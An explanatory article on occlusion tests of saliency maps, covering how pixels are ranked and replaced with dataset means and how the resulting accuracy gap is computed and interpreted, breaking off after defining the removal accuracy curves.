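# Occlusion Tests of Saliency Maps: Removing the Highest- and Lowest-Ranked Pixels and Comparing Accuracy

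## Saliency maps and the question the occlusion test asks

A saliency map gives each pixel in an image a score meant to show how much that pixel matters to a classifier's output. The occlusion test checks the map by comparing the classifier's accuracy when the highest-ranked pixels are overwritten with its accuracy when the lowest-ranked pixels are overwritten. If the ranking is right, accuracy should fall much more in the first case. Researchers have used versions of this test since 2015 to compare methods of explaining neural networks, and they have disagreed for nearly as long about what the results mean.

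An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes one number, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest logit, $\operatorname{argmax}_c S_c(x)$, where $S_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ on image $x$. Most networks then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $P_c = \exp S_c / \sum_j \exp S_j$, which preserves their order. Accuracy is the share of test images on which the prediction matches the label. It is a coarse measure because the correct class's logit can fall a long way before another class overtakes it and the prediction becomes wrong.

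### The input gradient and the maps built on it

The simplest gradient-based saliency map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear classifier, where the logit is a weighted sum of pixel values, $S_c(x) = w_c^T x + b_c$, and the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. Near a given image $x_0$, a linear function also approximates the logit of a deep network. Its weights are the partial derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x$ at $x_0$, which together form the input gradient. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. The whole map takes one backward pass through the network to compute.

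A large derivative marks a pixel where a small change moves the logit a lot. Overwriting a pixel is usually a larger change, and overwriting thousands at once certainly is, so the definition of a derivative does not guarantee that the gradient will predict the effect of occlusion. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example where it does not. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

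Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from a baseline image $x'$ (often a black one) to the real image, and multiplies the result by the distance each pixel has travelled:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the change in output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to the change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$.

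SmoothGrad aims to reduce the visual noise in raw gradient maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that the derivative for a single pixel can change sharply between two images that a person cannot tell apart, so they added random noise to the image many times, computed a gradient map for each noisy copy and averaged the maps. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range produced maps that looked good, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference.

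Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. The argument for this method is that in a linear model, the product equals the pixel's contribution to the sum. The drawback is that a pixel with value zero always scores zero, so if zero encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes its map at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. This layer holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which shows where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class logit with respect to it, sums the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. In the widely used VGG network, the result is a 14 by 14 grid. When this grid is stretched over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a patch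 16 pixels wide, so Grad-CAM ranks regions more than individual pixels.

The usual comparison for all of these is layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method is designed to pass the output score backwards from layer to layer, keeping the total constant, until every pixel has a share of it.

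These methods often give different rankings for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5. They conclude that no method is free of assumptions. Anyone using a map to find out what a network relies on therefore has to choose a method, and looking at the maps is a poor way to do it.

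### Why a sensible-looking map can be wrong

A saliency map is plausible if it looks right to a person, which for a photograph usually means that the bright pixels sit on the object. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model responds to, whether or not it looks sensible. Suppose a network has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them. A map that highlights the grass looks wrong, but it is more useful than a plausible, unfaithful map that highlights the cow, because it shows that the network relies on the grass.

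Early on, Simonyan and colleagues wrote of the pixels with large gradients that "one can expect that such pixels correspond to the object location". They had some evidence for this. Boxes drawn from their maps had a 46.4 per cent error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, even though their network had not been trained on any boxes. This shows that gradients carry information about where objects are, but it doesn't show whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones that the prediction depends on.

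Handwritten digits are a clear case where a saliency map should not be judged by how well it matches the object. A 3 lacks the strokes that close the left side of an 8. Bach and colleagues found that their maps gave high scores to blank pixels there, and that inverting the highest-scoring ones quickly destroyed the network's prediction of "3" and turned the digit into an 8. If the maps had been scored against an outline of the digit, those pixels would have counted as mistakes.

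Measures of plausibility and faithfulness can also rank saliency methods differently. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, used a map's compressed file size as a rough measure of how easily a person can read it. On the VGG-16 network, integrated gradients produced maps of 5,795 bytes on average, against 698 for maps made by covering one patch of the image at a time. Integrated gradients were the hardest to read by this measure, yet removing the pixels they ranked highest lowered the network's score faster, at first, than removing those ranked highest by any other method. In one example, a picture of a dog lost most of its score after 10 per cent of its pixels were removed, though it looked almost untouched to a person. The ranking picked out pixels to which the network was extremely sensitive, but not necessarily everything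 in the picture that identifies the dog.

A saliency map cannot be checked directly against the true importance of each pixel, because no record of that importance exists for a network trained on ordinary photographs. The labels give only the class of each image, not which pixels produced the logit. Samek and colleagues point out in the same review that an expert cannot supply the answer by hand either, because the expert would already have to understand how the network decides, which would make the map largely unnecessary. Smilkov and colleagues had the same problem with SmoothGrad. They judged their maps by eye and granted that the noise in raw gradient maps might accurately reflect a network that depends on scattered pixels.

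The remaining option is to change the image and see how the model's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus had already done this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they covered portions of an image to find out which ones mattered for its classification. The occlusion test instead starts from a finished saliency map and covers parts of the image to check the map.

### The assumption and the five steps

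In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) stated an assumption that users of gradient maps mostly leave implicit. They assumed that a pixel matters more to the model's prediction when the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to that pixel has a larger magnitude. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients rely on adapted versions of this assumption, since both average input gradients taken at nearby or intermediate images.

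Testing whether the highest-ranked pixels matter more than the lowest-ranked ones requires removing each group and comparing the results. Suppose accuracy falls by 30 points when the top tenth of the pixels is removed. The network might lose 30 points when any tenth of the image is removed, and only removing the bottom tenth as well can show whether the ranking makes a difference. Shah and colleagues criticized earlier tests for using only the top of the ranking, and their own test compares both ends using classifiers retrained on the altered images.

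Their paper also describes gradients, more loosely, as highlighting "discriminative task-relevant features". This is easy to confuse with the first wording, but a patch of an image can carry plenty of information about the correct label even if a particular network ignores it. Such a patch is discriminative for the task but irrelevant to the model. The occlusion test keeps the original network, so its results bear on the first wording, which is about the model.

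1. Take a trained classifier and a set of labelled images held back from training. Compute a saliency map for each image, usually from the logit of the predicted class.
2. Sort the pixels of each image by their scores. For the input gradient the score is a magnitude, so the sign of the derivative plays no part.
3. Choose a fraction, say 10 per cent, and make two altered copies of every image. In one copy, overwrite the highest-ranked 10 per cent of pixels with the average value over the dataset, usually one value per colour channel. In the other copy, overwrite the lowest-ranked 10 per cent in the same way.
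4. Run the classifier, with its weights unchanged, on both sets of copies and record its accuracy on each.
5. Subtract the accuracy with the top pixels gone from the accuracy with the bottom pixels gone. Repeat the whole procedure at other fractions.

The overwriting in step 3 is called mean replacement. Top-first removal starts with the highest-ranked pixel and works down, and papers abbreviate it as MoRF ("most relevant first") or MIF. Bottom-first removal starts with the lowest-ranked pixel and works up, and is abbreviated as LeRF or LIF. The difference in step 5 is called the accuracy gap. Testers often add a random baseline, which is the accuracy after removing the same number of pixels in random order. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, removing 10 per cent means replacing about 5,000 pixels in each copy. The gap should be positive if the assumption holds, and should average zero for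 a random ranking.

### From flipped digits to current use

The test grew out of an experiment on black-and-white digits. Bach and colleagues took images of 983 fours and 1,011 threes, scaled them so that white was −1 and black was 1, and flipped pixels by multiplying them by −1. The prediction for the true digit dropped sharply when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, but declined only slowly when they began with pixels scored close to zero. Relevance propagation gives negative scores to pixels that count against a class, so the unimportant pixels lie in the middle of the ranking rather than at the bottom. With gradient magnitudes, which are never negative, the unimportant pixels are the lowest-ranked ones.

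Flipping works because nearly every pixel in these digits is close to its minimum or maximum value. Pixels in a colour photograph have no natural opposite. Bach and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, noting that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

In the same year, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended the method to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, most relevant square first, for 100 squares or 15.7 per cent of the image, and tracked the fall in the class score over 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They used random values rather than a fixed fill so that a region would count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. Relevance propagation performed best on all three datasets. Gradient maps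 did poorly, and on SUN397 they did worse than a random order of squares. The classifier used for SUN397 had been trained on a different dataset, MIT Places, and on images from that dataset gradient maps beat the random order, at least for the first squares. The result for the same method and network therefore depended on the images.

Two years later, Sundararajan and colleagues raised a lasting objection to the test. The score may drop simply because an image with scrambled patches is unlike anything in the training data. None of the empirical checks they could think of separated the effects of altering the image from faults in the model or the map, so they judged methods by mathematical axioms instead.

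Most researchers in the field kept using occlusion tests. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) rank pixels, remove them starting with the least relevant, and fill the holes with the channel mean. They record the probability of the target class instead of the accuracy used in the five steps above. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network than those of 2015, the area under the probability curve (higher is better) was 40.2 for SmoothGrad, 41.7 for gradient times input, 54.0 for integrated gradients and about 55 for two versions of relevance propagation. Their own method, which searches directly for a small set of pixels that preserves the output, reached 68.1. They acknowledge the objection about unfamiliar images and add a second test with a more natural filling, removing the least relevant pixels first in one run and the most relevant first in another.

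In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) measure accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, include a random baseline, and call pixel removal a "standard" protocol. They describe removing the most salient pixels first, but in their results they credit two methods with raising accuracy by removing a few irrelevant pixels and praise others for keeping relevant pixels in place, which only makes sense if the least salient pixels are removed first. The error matters because accuracy that stays high counts in a map's favor when the least salient pixels are removed first, but against it when the order is reversed.

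## Ranking the pixels and replacing them with the dataset mean

Before removing any pixels, the tester has to decide how to sort the saliency scores and what colour to give the removed pixels. Two papers that report an accuracy gap may have used quite different methods for these steps. Both decisions affect the size of the gap, and in simple cases they can reverse its sign.

### Signed scores and magnitudes

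For the input gradient, testers usually sort by magnitude, so "lowest-ranked" means "irrelevant". (Squaring the derivatives of a single map gives the same order.)

Relevance propagation, integrated gradients and gradient times input also produce negative scores, which mark pixels that count against the class. If the tester sorts the scores from most positive to most negative, these pixels rank lowest, and removing them first should initially raise the class score. If the tester ranks by magnitude instead, removing the lowest-ranked pixels first should initially leave the class score roughly unchanged.

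Bach and colleagues checked in 2015 that negative scores have this meaning. They took handwritten threes, computed a map for the wrong class, "8", and flipped the pixels that the map marked as evidence against an 8. The classifier then classified the digit as an 8, as it had when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels. Turning fours into nines worked less well. The score for "9" rose only moderately, and the altered digit was not clearly a nine.

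Sorting pixels by magnitude and sorting them by signed score can give very different results for the same map. In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) trained a network on Food101, a set of food photographs, and measured the area between the logit curves for bottom-first and top-first removal, which is zero for a random order. Integrated gradients gave 22.6 when sorted by magnitude and 11.6 when sorted by signed score. They then trained a second network on images with random pixels and squares blanked out, so that holes would be more familiar to it. On this network the order reversed, with 29.4 for magnitudes and 67.7 for signed scores. The order also reversed on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs.

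Brocki and Chung suspect that replacing any pixels disrupts an ordinary network, and that this disruption hides the benefit of removing counter-evidence. Their curves fit this explanation. On the second network, the logit rose as the most negative pixels were replaced and fell only later, whereas on the ordinary network it fell from the start. Signed scores did not always do worse on the ordinary network, since SmoothGrad multiplied by the input did better with them on both networks. A gap from a signed ranking is not comparable with a gap from a magnitude ranking, because the signed one can include a rise above the original score.

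If an input can be negative, the sign of its gradient alone does not show whether it adds to the output or subtracts from it. For example, the derivative of $f(x) = \omega x$ is $\omega$ whether $x$ is positive or negative. Brocki and Chung therefore multiply gradients by the input before they use the sign.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compared signed gradients with their absolute values on sound recordings. They set the highest- or lowest-ranked parts of a sound wave to zero and measured the area between the two accuracy curves, normalised by the total loss of accuracy. Signed gradients scored 0.010, hardly more than the 0.003 of a random order, while their absolute values scored 0.108. For the frequency components of brain recordings, signed gradients did better, at 0.718 against 0.489, so taking absolute values does not always improve the result. They made no such comparison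 for images, where they used absolute values throughout.

### Colour channels, regions and the choice of class

A colour pixel has three scores, one per channel, but the test replaces all three values together. The tester has to merge the scores into one, and papers differ on how:

- Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value, and *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces a variant of integrated gradients, uses the same rule.
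- Brocki and Chung add up the absolute values for their magnitude rankings.
- Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, add the three scores with their signs and then take the absolute value of the sum.
- Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, add the signed scores for ImageNet photographs, but for a set of artificial scenes they discard the negative scores and add the squares of the rest.

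Suppose pixel A has channel scores of 2, −2 and 0, and pixel B has 1, 1 and 1. Pixel A ranks higher by the largest absolute value (2 against 1) and by the sum of absolute values (4 against 3), but B ranks higher by the signed sum (3 against 0). If the scores are contributions to the output, the signed sum is the better rule, because replacing a pixel removes all three contributions at once and those of A cancel. This argument does not apply to raw gradients, because two derivatives of opposite sign cancel only if the replacement shifts both channels by matching amounts.

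Testers also differ in how much they remove at a time. A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches, and many maps made for it have only one value per patch. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, therefore remove whole patches from a 14 by 14 grid, in steps of about 5 per cent of the picture. Others use superpixels, which follow the colours and edges of the image and vary in size. If a map scores each pixel, the tester must combine those scores into one for each region. Adding them favours large superpixels, while averaging can hide a few strong pixels among many weak ones. The test then evaluates only the ranking of regions, so a map can do well even if its fine detail is wrong.

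Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so regions that count against the class tie at the bottom of the ranking with regions that do not matter. When the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first, the order among these tied regions is arbitrary.

Finally, a map explains the score of one class, and the tester can choose the predicted class or the true one. Samek and colleagues used the predicted class in 2015, so they needed no labels, and Kakati and Puhan do the same. The two classes are identical when the network classifies an image correctly, and Trędowicz and colleagues include only such images. On a misclassified image, the map for the predicted class marks the pixels that support the wrong class. Removing the top pixels may correct the prediction, which raises accuracy and narrows the gap even though the map describes the model correctly.

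With a weak classifier, this could affect a large share of the images. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency maps on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant) and classifies 57 per cent correctly. They also measured how much a map gains from being specific to one class. For Grad-CAM, the area under the confidence curve in top-first removal was 0.336, where lower is better. When they averaged the maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, the area rose to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order.

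### Why testers use the mean, and which mean

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the tester must replace pixels instead of deleting them. Samek and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a good replacement should remove information without adding structure of its own, greatly distorting the image's statistics, or taking the image far from real photographs. The dataset mean is a reasonable attempt at this. It is the same for every image, so the colour itself contains no information about the picture it covers. It is also a moderate change, since no other constant is closer to the dataset's pixels in average squared distance.

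The term "dataset mean" can refer to more than one quantity. Let $x_{n,p,c}$ be the value of channel $c$ at position $p$ in image $n$, for $N$ images of $P$ pixels each.

- The mean per channel is $\mu_c = \frac{1}{NP}\sum_{n,p} x_{n,p,c}$. It gives one flat colour for all holes in all images.
- The mean per location is $\mu_{p,c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} x_{n,p,c}$. Samek and colleagues used this one, having noticed that the tops of photographs often show bright sky. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean of some pixels was above 0.55. A hole filled in this way is not quite uniform.
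- The mean per image is $\mu_{n,c} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} x_{n,p,c}$. It blends in better, but it preserves some information about the image, such as whether it shows a scene at night.
- The median can take the place of the mean. Kibria and Lafond use the median of each channel over the training set, which they expect to cause fewer artefacts than filling with zeros.

Many networks receive normalised inputs, $z = (x - \mu_c)/\sigma_c$, where $\sigma_c$ is the channel's standard deviation. A pixel with the value $\mu_c$ becomes exactly 0, so replacing pixels with the mean is the same as setting them to zero in the normalised input. Kakati and Puhan define their mean colour this way. Trędowicz and colleagues fill with the channel-wise mean of the normalised input, which is about zero if taken over the dataset, but not if taken over a single image.

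As a result, "zero" can mean different colours in different papers, or even within one. Brocki and Chung set removed pixels to zero on all three of their datasets. For Food101, they had normalised the images by the training set's mean and standard deviation, so zero was the mean colour. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they had scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so zero was a medium grey. Poolpol and colleagues also used normalised scans, but their "black" filling was −10, which is ten standard deviations below the mean and darker than anything in their test scans.

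A mean pixel value is meaningless for some images. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses wafer maps, in which each pixel records the state of one chip on a silicon wafer and 0 stands for the background. The average of these codes may not match any state a chip can have. The paper's main experiments replace pixels with zeros instead.

### What replacement does to a linear score

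A linear score shows exactly how the ranking and the replacement interact. Take $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, and let the tester replace every pixel in a set $S$ with its mean $\mu_i$. The altered image $x_S$ has the score

$$f(x_S) = \sum_{i \notin S} w_i x_i + \sum_{i \in S} w_i \mu_i + b,$$

and subtracting the original score leaves

$$f(x_S) - f(x) = -\sum_{i \in S} w_i (x_i - \mu_i).$$

When the score is linear in the pixels, the effect of replacing a pixel with the dataset mean depends on its weight $w_i$ and on how far its value is from the mean. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixel is $w_i$, so a gradient map ranks the pixels by $|w_i|$ alone. A pixel with a large weight therefore ranks near the top even if its value already equals the mean, in which case replacing it does not change the score.

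In an example with four pixels, every mean is 0.5, $b$ is 0, and the original score is $1.5 + 0.9 - 0.2 + 0.4 = 2.6$.

| Pixel | $w_i$ | $x_i$ | $x_i - \mu_i$ | $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ | Score after replacing only this pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2.45 |

Ranking by $|w_i|$ puts pixel 1 at the top and pixel 4 at the bottom. Removing pixel 1 leaves the score at 2.6, and removing pixel 4 lowers it to 2.45, so the gap is $2.45 - 2.6 = -0.15$. A negative gap therefore doesn't prove that a map is bad, since the gradient here is exactly right about the model. Ranking by $|w_i(x_i - \mu_i)|$ instead puts pixel 3 at the top and pixel 1 at the bottom. Removing pixel 3 lowers the score to 1.8, and removing pixel 1 leaves it at 2.6, so the gap is 0.8.

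The gap also changes sign with the number of pixels removed. Removing the top two pixels in the gradient ranking gives a score of 1.8, and removing the bottom two gives 2.05, a gap of 0.25. With three pixels from each end, the gap is −0.15 again.

Multiplying the gradient by the input helps only if the mean is zero. The product $w_i x_i$ is how much a linear score drops when the tester sets input $i$ to zero. In the example, the products are 1.5, 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4. Pixel 1 ranks first and pixel 3 last, whether or not the ranking uses the signs, and the gap is $1.8 - 2.6 = -0.8$, which is worse than for the plain gradient. If the tester subtracts the mean from the inputs first, however, the same method computes $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the score drops when the mean replaces input $i$. For a linear score, integrated gradients also give this product if the baseline is the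 mean image, but they give $w_i x_i$ if the baseline is black.

Even a map with the exact effects can produce no gap if the tester sorts it by magnitude. Suppose four pixels have $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ values of 0.8, −0.7, 0.1 and 0. Replacing the two largest in magnitude lowers the score by 0.1, because the first lowers it by 0.8 and the second raises it by 0.7. Replacing the two smallest also lowers the score by 0.1, so the gap is zero. With signed sorting, replacing the top two lowers the score by 0.9 and replacing the bottom two raises it by 0.7, so the gap is 1.6. For a linear score, no other order can give a larger gap at any fraction, because the signed order puts the largest possible total at the top and the smallest at the bottom. This is a good reason to expect signed rankings to do well when nothing else disturbs the network, as they did on Brocki and Chung's second network.

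The gradient is still the wrong ranking when results are averaged over many images. A linear model has the same weights for every image, so ranking by gradient removes the same pixels from all of them. If $\mu_i$ is the mean at each location over these same images, the differences $x_i - \mu_i$ average to zero, and the average score of any fixed class does not change, whichever pixels are removed. The test can detect an effect only because it uses each image's own class, and images of one class differ from the overall average.

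Accuracy also depends on how the classes compare. A prediction changes when the logit of some class $j$ exceeds that of class $c$, so a pixel's effect on accuracy depends on the difference between the two classes' weights, $w_{c,i} - w_{j,i}$. A pixel that adds the same amount to every logit can have a large gradient and no influence on accuracy.

### What changes in a nonlinear network

In a deep network the gradient depends on the image. Near the original image, the derivative $g_i$ takes the place of $w_i$, and for small changes the score falls by about $\sum_{i \in S} g_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. Mean replacement is usually a large change. For a smooth function, with $\delta_i = x_i - \mu_i$, the next term in the expansion gives

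$$f(x_S) \approx f(x) - \sum_{i \in S} g_i \delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in S} H_{ij}\, \delta_i \delta_j,$$

where the second derivative $H_{ij}$ measures how the gradient at pixel $i$ changes with the value of pixel $j$. Replacing one pixel can therefore change how much another one matters. Testers nevertheless tend to compute the ranking once, on the intact image, and keep it while the image fills up with holes.

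A product of two inputs shows the effect. Let $f = ab$, where both inputs have the value 1 and a mean of 0. Replacing $a$, $b$, or both with the mean changes the output from 1 to 0. A method that splits this change equally gives each input a score of 0.5. The scores add up to the whole change from the baseline, a property Sarpong and Commey call completeness, but each is only half the effect of removing that input alone.

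Kakati and Puhan split products in this way inside VMamba, a recent type of image classifier that multiplies many of its internal signals. Their scores add up to the change in the logit with a typical relative error of about one part in ten million, but they warn that this decomposition does not predict the effect of removing part of the input or the network.

Redundant evidence has the opposite effect. With $f = \max(a, b)$ and the same values, replacing one input changes nothing, and replacing both reduces the output to 0. Similarly, if a network can recognise a dog by either its head or its paws, the top-first curve could stay flat until both were replaced, even if the map ranked them correctly.

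In a nonlinear network, a small or negative gap can come from interactions between pixels, from pixels that already have the mean colour, or from a wrong map, and the gap alone does not show which. A large positive gap is easier to interpret because it means that replacing the top pixels reduced accuracy more than replacing the bottom ones, though this result applies only to replacement with the dataset mean.

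### How well the mean removes information

According to the linear formula, mean replacement hardly alters a region whose colours are close to the mean. An early comparison suggests that this weakness is noticeable in photographs. In an appendix to their 2015 paper, Samek and colleagues ranked the regions of images from SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, by relevance propagation and then filled them in four ways:

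- uniform noise, in which every pixel gets a random colour and all colours are equally likely;
- Dirichlet noise, in which every pixel gets a random colour from a distribution meant to match the colours of natural images;
- a constant, which was the mean colour at that location over all images;
- blur, which smooths the pixels with a Gaussian filter 3 pixels wide (one standard deviation).

They removed regions in both orders and averaged the difference between the two curves,

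$$\frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) \right\rangle,$$

where $k$ is the number of regions replaced, $f$ is the class score before the softmax, and the angle brackets stand for the average over images.

Blur left so much information in place that the score fell slowly even when the most relevant regions were replaced first. Replacing regions with the mean did not cause an abrupt fall either. Both kinds of noise lowered the score much more than blur or the mean did. They also lowered it more when the least relevant regions were replaced first, but the difference between the two orders was still considerably larger than for blur or the mean.

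Noise is not necessarily the better choice. It may have erased evidence that the mean left behind, or it may have disrupted the network's predictions, especially in the places that most affect the score. Samek and colleagues say that their measure reflects the quality of the map, the classifier and the filling all at once. Their main experiments used a filling to compare maps, but here they relied on a map to compare fillings. They also compared the fillings on only one kind of map and one dataset, whose images differed from those the network was trained on.

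The failure is more extreme when each region gets its own mean colour. LIME, a popular method that explains a prediction by covering up superpixels, fills them this way. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) use a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83 per cent probability. When they filled every superpixel but one with its own mean colour, the probability fell only to 77 per cent. When they used black instead, it fell to 9 per cent. The mean colours preserve many of the edges and the rough layout of the image, so the network can still recognise the dog.

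Sokol and Flach repeated this with 100 ImageNet photographs and the Inception v3 network. They divided each photograph into between 5 and 40 superpixels, covered a growing number of them in random order, and compared eight ways of colouring them: six fixed colours, a random colour for each superpixel, and the superpixel's own mean. The fixed and random colours changed the predicted probability by similar amounts. The superpixel's own mean changed it less, and the difference grew as the superpixels became smaller. This is expected because small areas tend to have a uniform colour. If a superpixel were a single pixel, its mean would be that pixel's colour, and the replacement would change nothing.

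The dataset mean does not have this problem, since it gives every removed region the same colour. Sokol and Flach did not test it, so their result should not count against it. Their similar results for different fixed colours also do not show that the choice of colour is harmless in an occlusion test. They chose superpixels at random and measured how much the probability changed, but did not test whether different colours would change the ranking of saliency maps.

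### The filling rule can decide which map comes first

Several papers from 2026 have looked at this last question. Hsieh and colleagues compared three ways of filling in removed pixels, using three convolutional networks on natural photographs and brain scans. They set the pixels to zero, interpolated them from their neighbours, or replaced them with "adversarial" values. To get the adversarial values, they slightly altered a copy of the whole image to raise the network's error as much as possible, enough to bring accuracy down to about chance, then copied pixels from it into the original. The following averages cover removal of up to half the image, on a scale where 1 is the accuracy lost when every pixel is replaced.

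| Filling | Ranking | Accuracy lost, top-first | Accuracy kept, bottom-first | Area between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Gradient | 0.826 | 0.484 | 0.314 |
| Zero | Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.788 | 0.555 |
| Zero | Random | 0.763 | 0.226 | −0.001 |
| Interpolation | Gradient | 0.713 | 0.711 | 0.426 |
| Interpolation | Grad-CAM | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.596 |
| Interpolation | Random | 0.535 | 0.487 | 0.022 |
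| Adversarial | Gradient | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.362 |
| Adversarial | Grad-CAM | 0.724 | 0.808 | 0.533 |
| Adversarial | Random | 0.527 | 0.473 | 0.000 |

When the removed pixels are replaced with zeros, the two removal orders give opposite rankings of the gradient and Grad-CAM. In top-first removal, the gradient appears to beat Grad-CAM, which does no better than a random order. In bottom-first removal, Grad-CAM is far ahead. This is probably because Grad-CAM removes large connected areas, whereas the gradient and the random order scatter small holes across the image, and scattered zeros greatly reduce accuracy wherever they fall. With the other two fillings, Grad-CAM does better in both orders.

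Hsieh and colleagues measured this agreement by ranking all their saliency methods twice, once per removal order, and correlating the two rankings. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the correlation was −0.62 with zeros, 0.76 with interpolation and 0.49 with adversarial values. Zeros had the lowest correlation in all nine combinations of image dataset and network. Hsieh and colleagues also checked for bias by testing whether a random order produces a gap. Zeros passed easily on images, so a filling can pass this check and still distort the comparison between real rankings. They also point out that interpolation can produce high agreement by leaving useful information in the image, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that a filling is good.

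In one test on medical images, a badly chosen constant made saliency methods barely distinguishable from chance. Poolpol and colleagues removed the highest-ranked patches first from breast scans and measured the area under the confidence curve. When they filled the patches with a very dark value, all the saliency methods and the random order scored between 0.346 and 0.358, close to the one third expected from guessing among three classes. When they filled with the lowest intensity in each scan, Grad-CAM scored 0.323 and the random order 0.476. They prefer to block patches from the network's computation, which requires no replacement value but is possible only with transformers. This gave 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.512 for the random order.

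The mean colour can also favour one method over another. When Kakati and Puhan filled with the mean colour on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the area between the curves was significantly larger for their own method than for a version of relevance propagation. The advantage disappeared when they filled with a blurred copy of the image. The two methods were then equivalent on the larger of two networks, and on the smaller one the new method was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. In the study of wafer maps, filling with blur instead of zeros moved one family of networks, Swin-Tiny, from the middle of the ranking to the bottom.

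Part of this dependence follows from the arithmetic of a linear score. Suppose the filling is adversarial and shifts each removed pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then changes by $-\varepsilon \sum_{i \in S} |w_i|$, so gradient magnitude ranks the pixels exactly right. In the four-pixel example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, removing pixel 1 lowers the score to 2.3 and removing pixel 4 lowers it to 2.55. The gap is 0.25, whereas mean replacement gave −0.15 for the same model, image and map.

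Hsieh and colleagues' results on sound recordings fit this pattern. A sound wave swings around zero, so setting parts of it to zero is close to mean replacement, and a map that accounts for the input's value should do well. With zeros, the area between the curves was 0.302 for the magnitude of integrated gradients and 0.108 for the magnitude of the gradient. With adversarial values the order reversed, with 0.174 for integrated gradients and 0.261 for the gradient. The results varied widely between datasets and networks, and on images the gradient scored lower than Grad-CAM even with adversarial values. The linear formula is therefore at best a rough guide to real networks.

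## Computing and reading the accuracy gap

After choosing a ranking and a filling, the tester counts the correct predictions for each removal and subtracts one accuracy from the other. Two maps with different strengths can have the same gap, and the result can change sign if the tester records a class score instead of accuracy.

### The two curves and the area between them

Take $N$ labelled images and a list of fractions, for example 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Let $T_k(x)$ be the copy of image $x$ in which the filling replaces the top-ranked share $k$ of the pixels, and $B_k(x)$ the copy in which it replaces the bottom-ranked share $k$. The accuracies for the two removal orders are

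$$A_T(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(T_k(x_n)) = y_n\big], \qquad A_B(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(B_k(x_n)) = y_n\big],$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $y_n$ is the label, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise.

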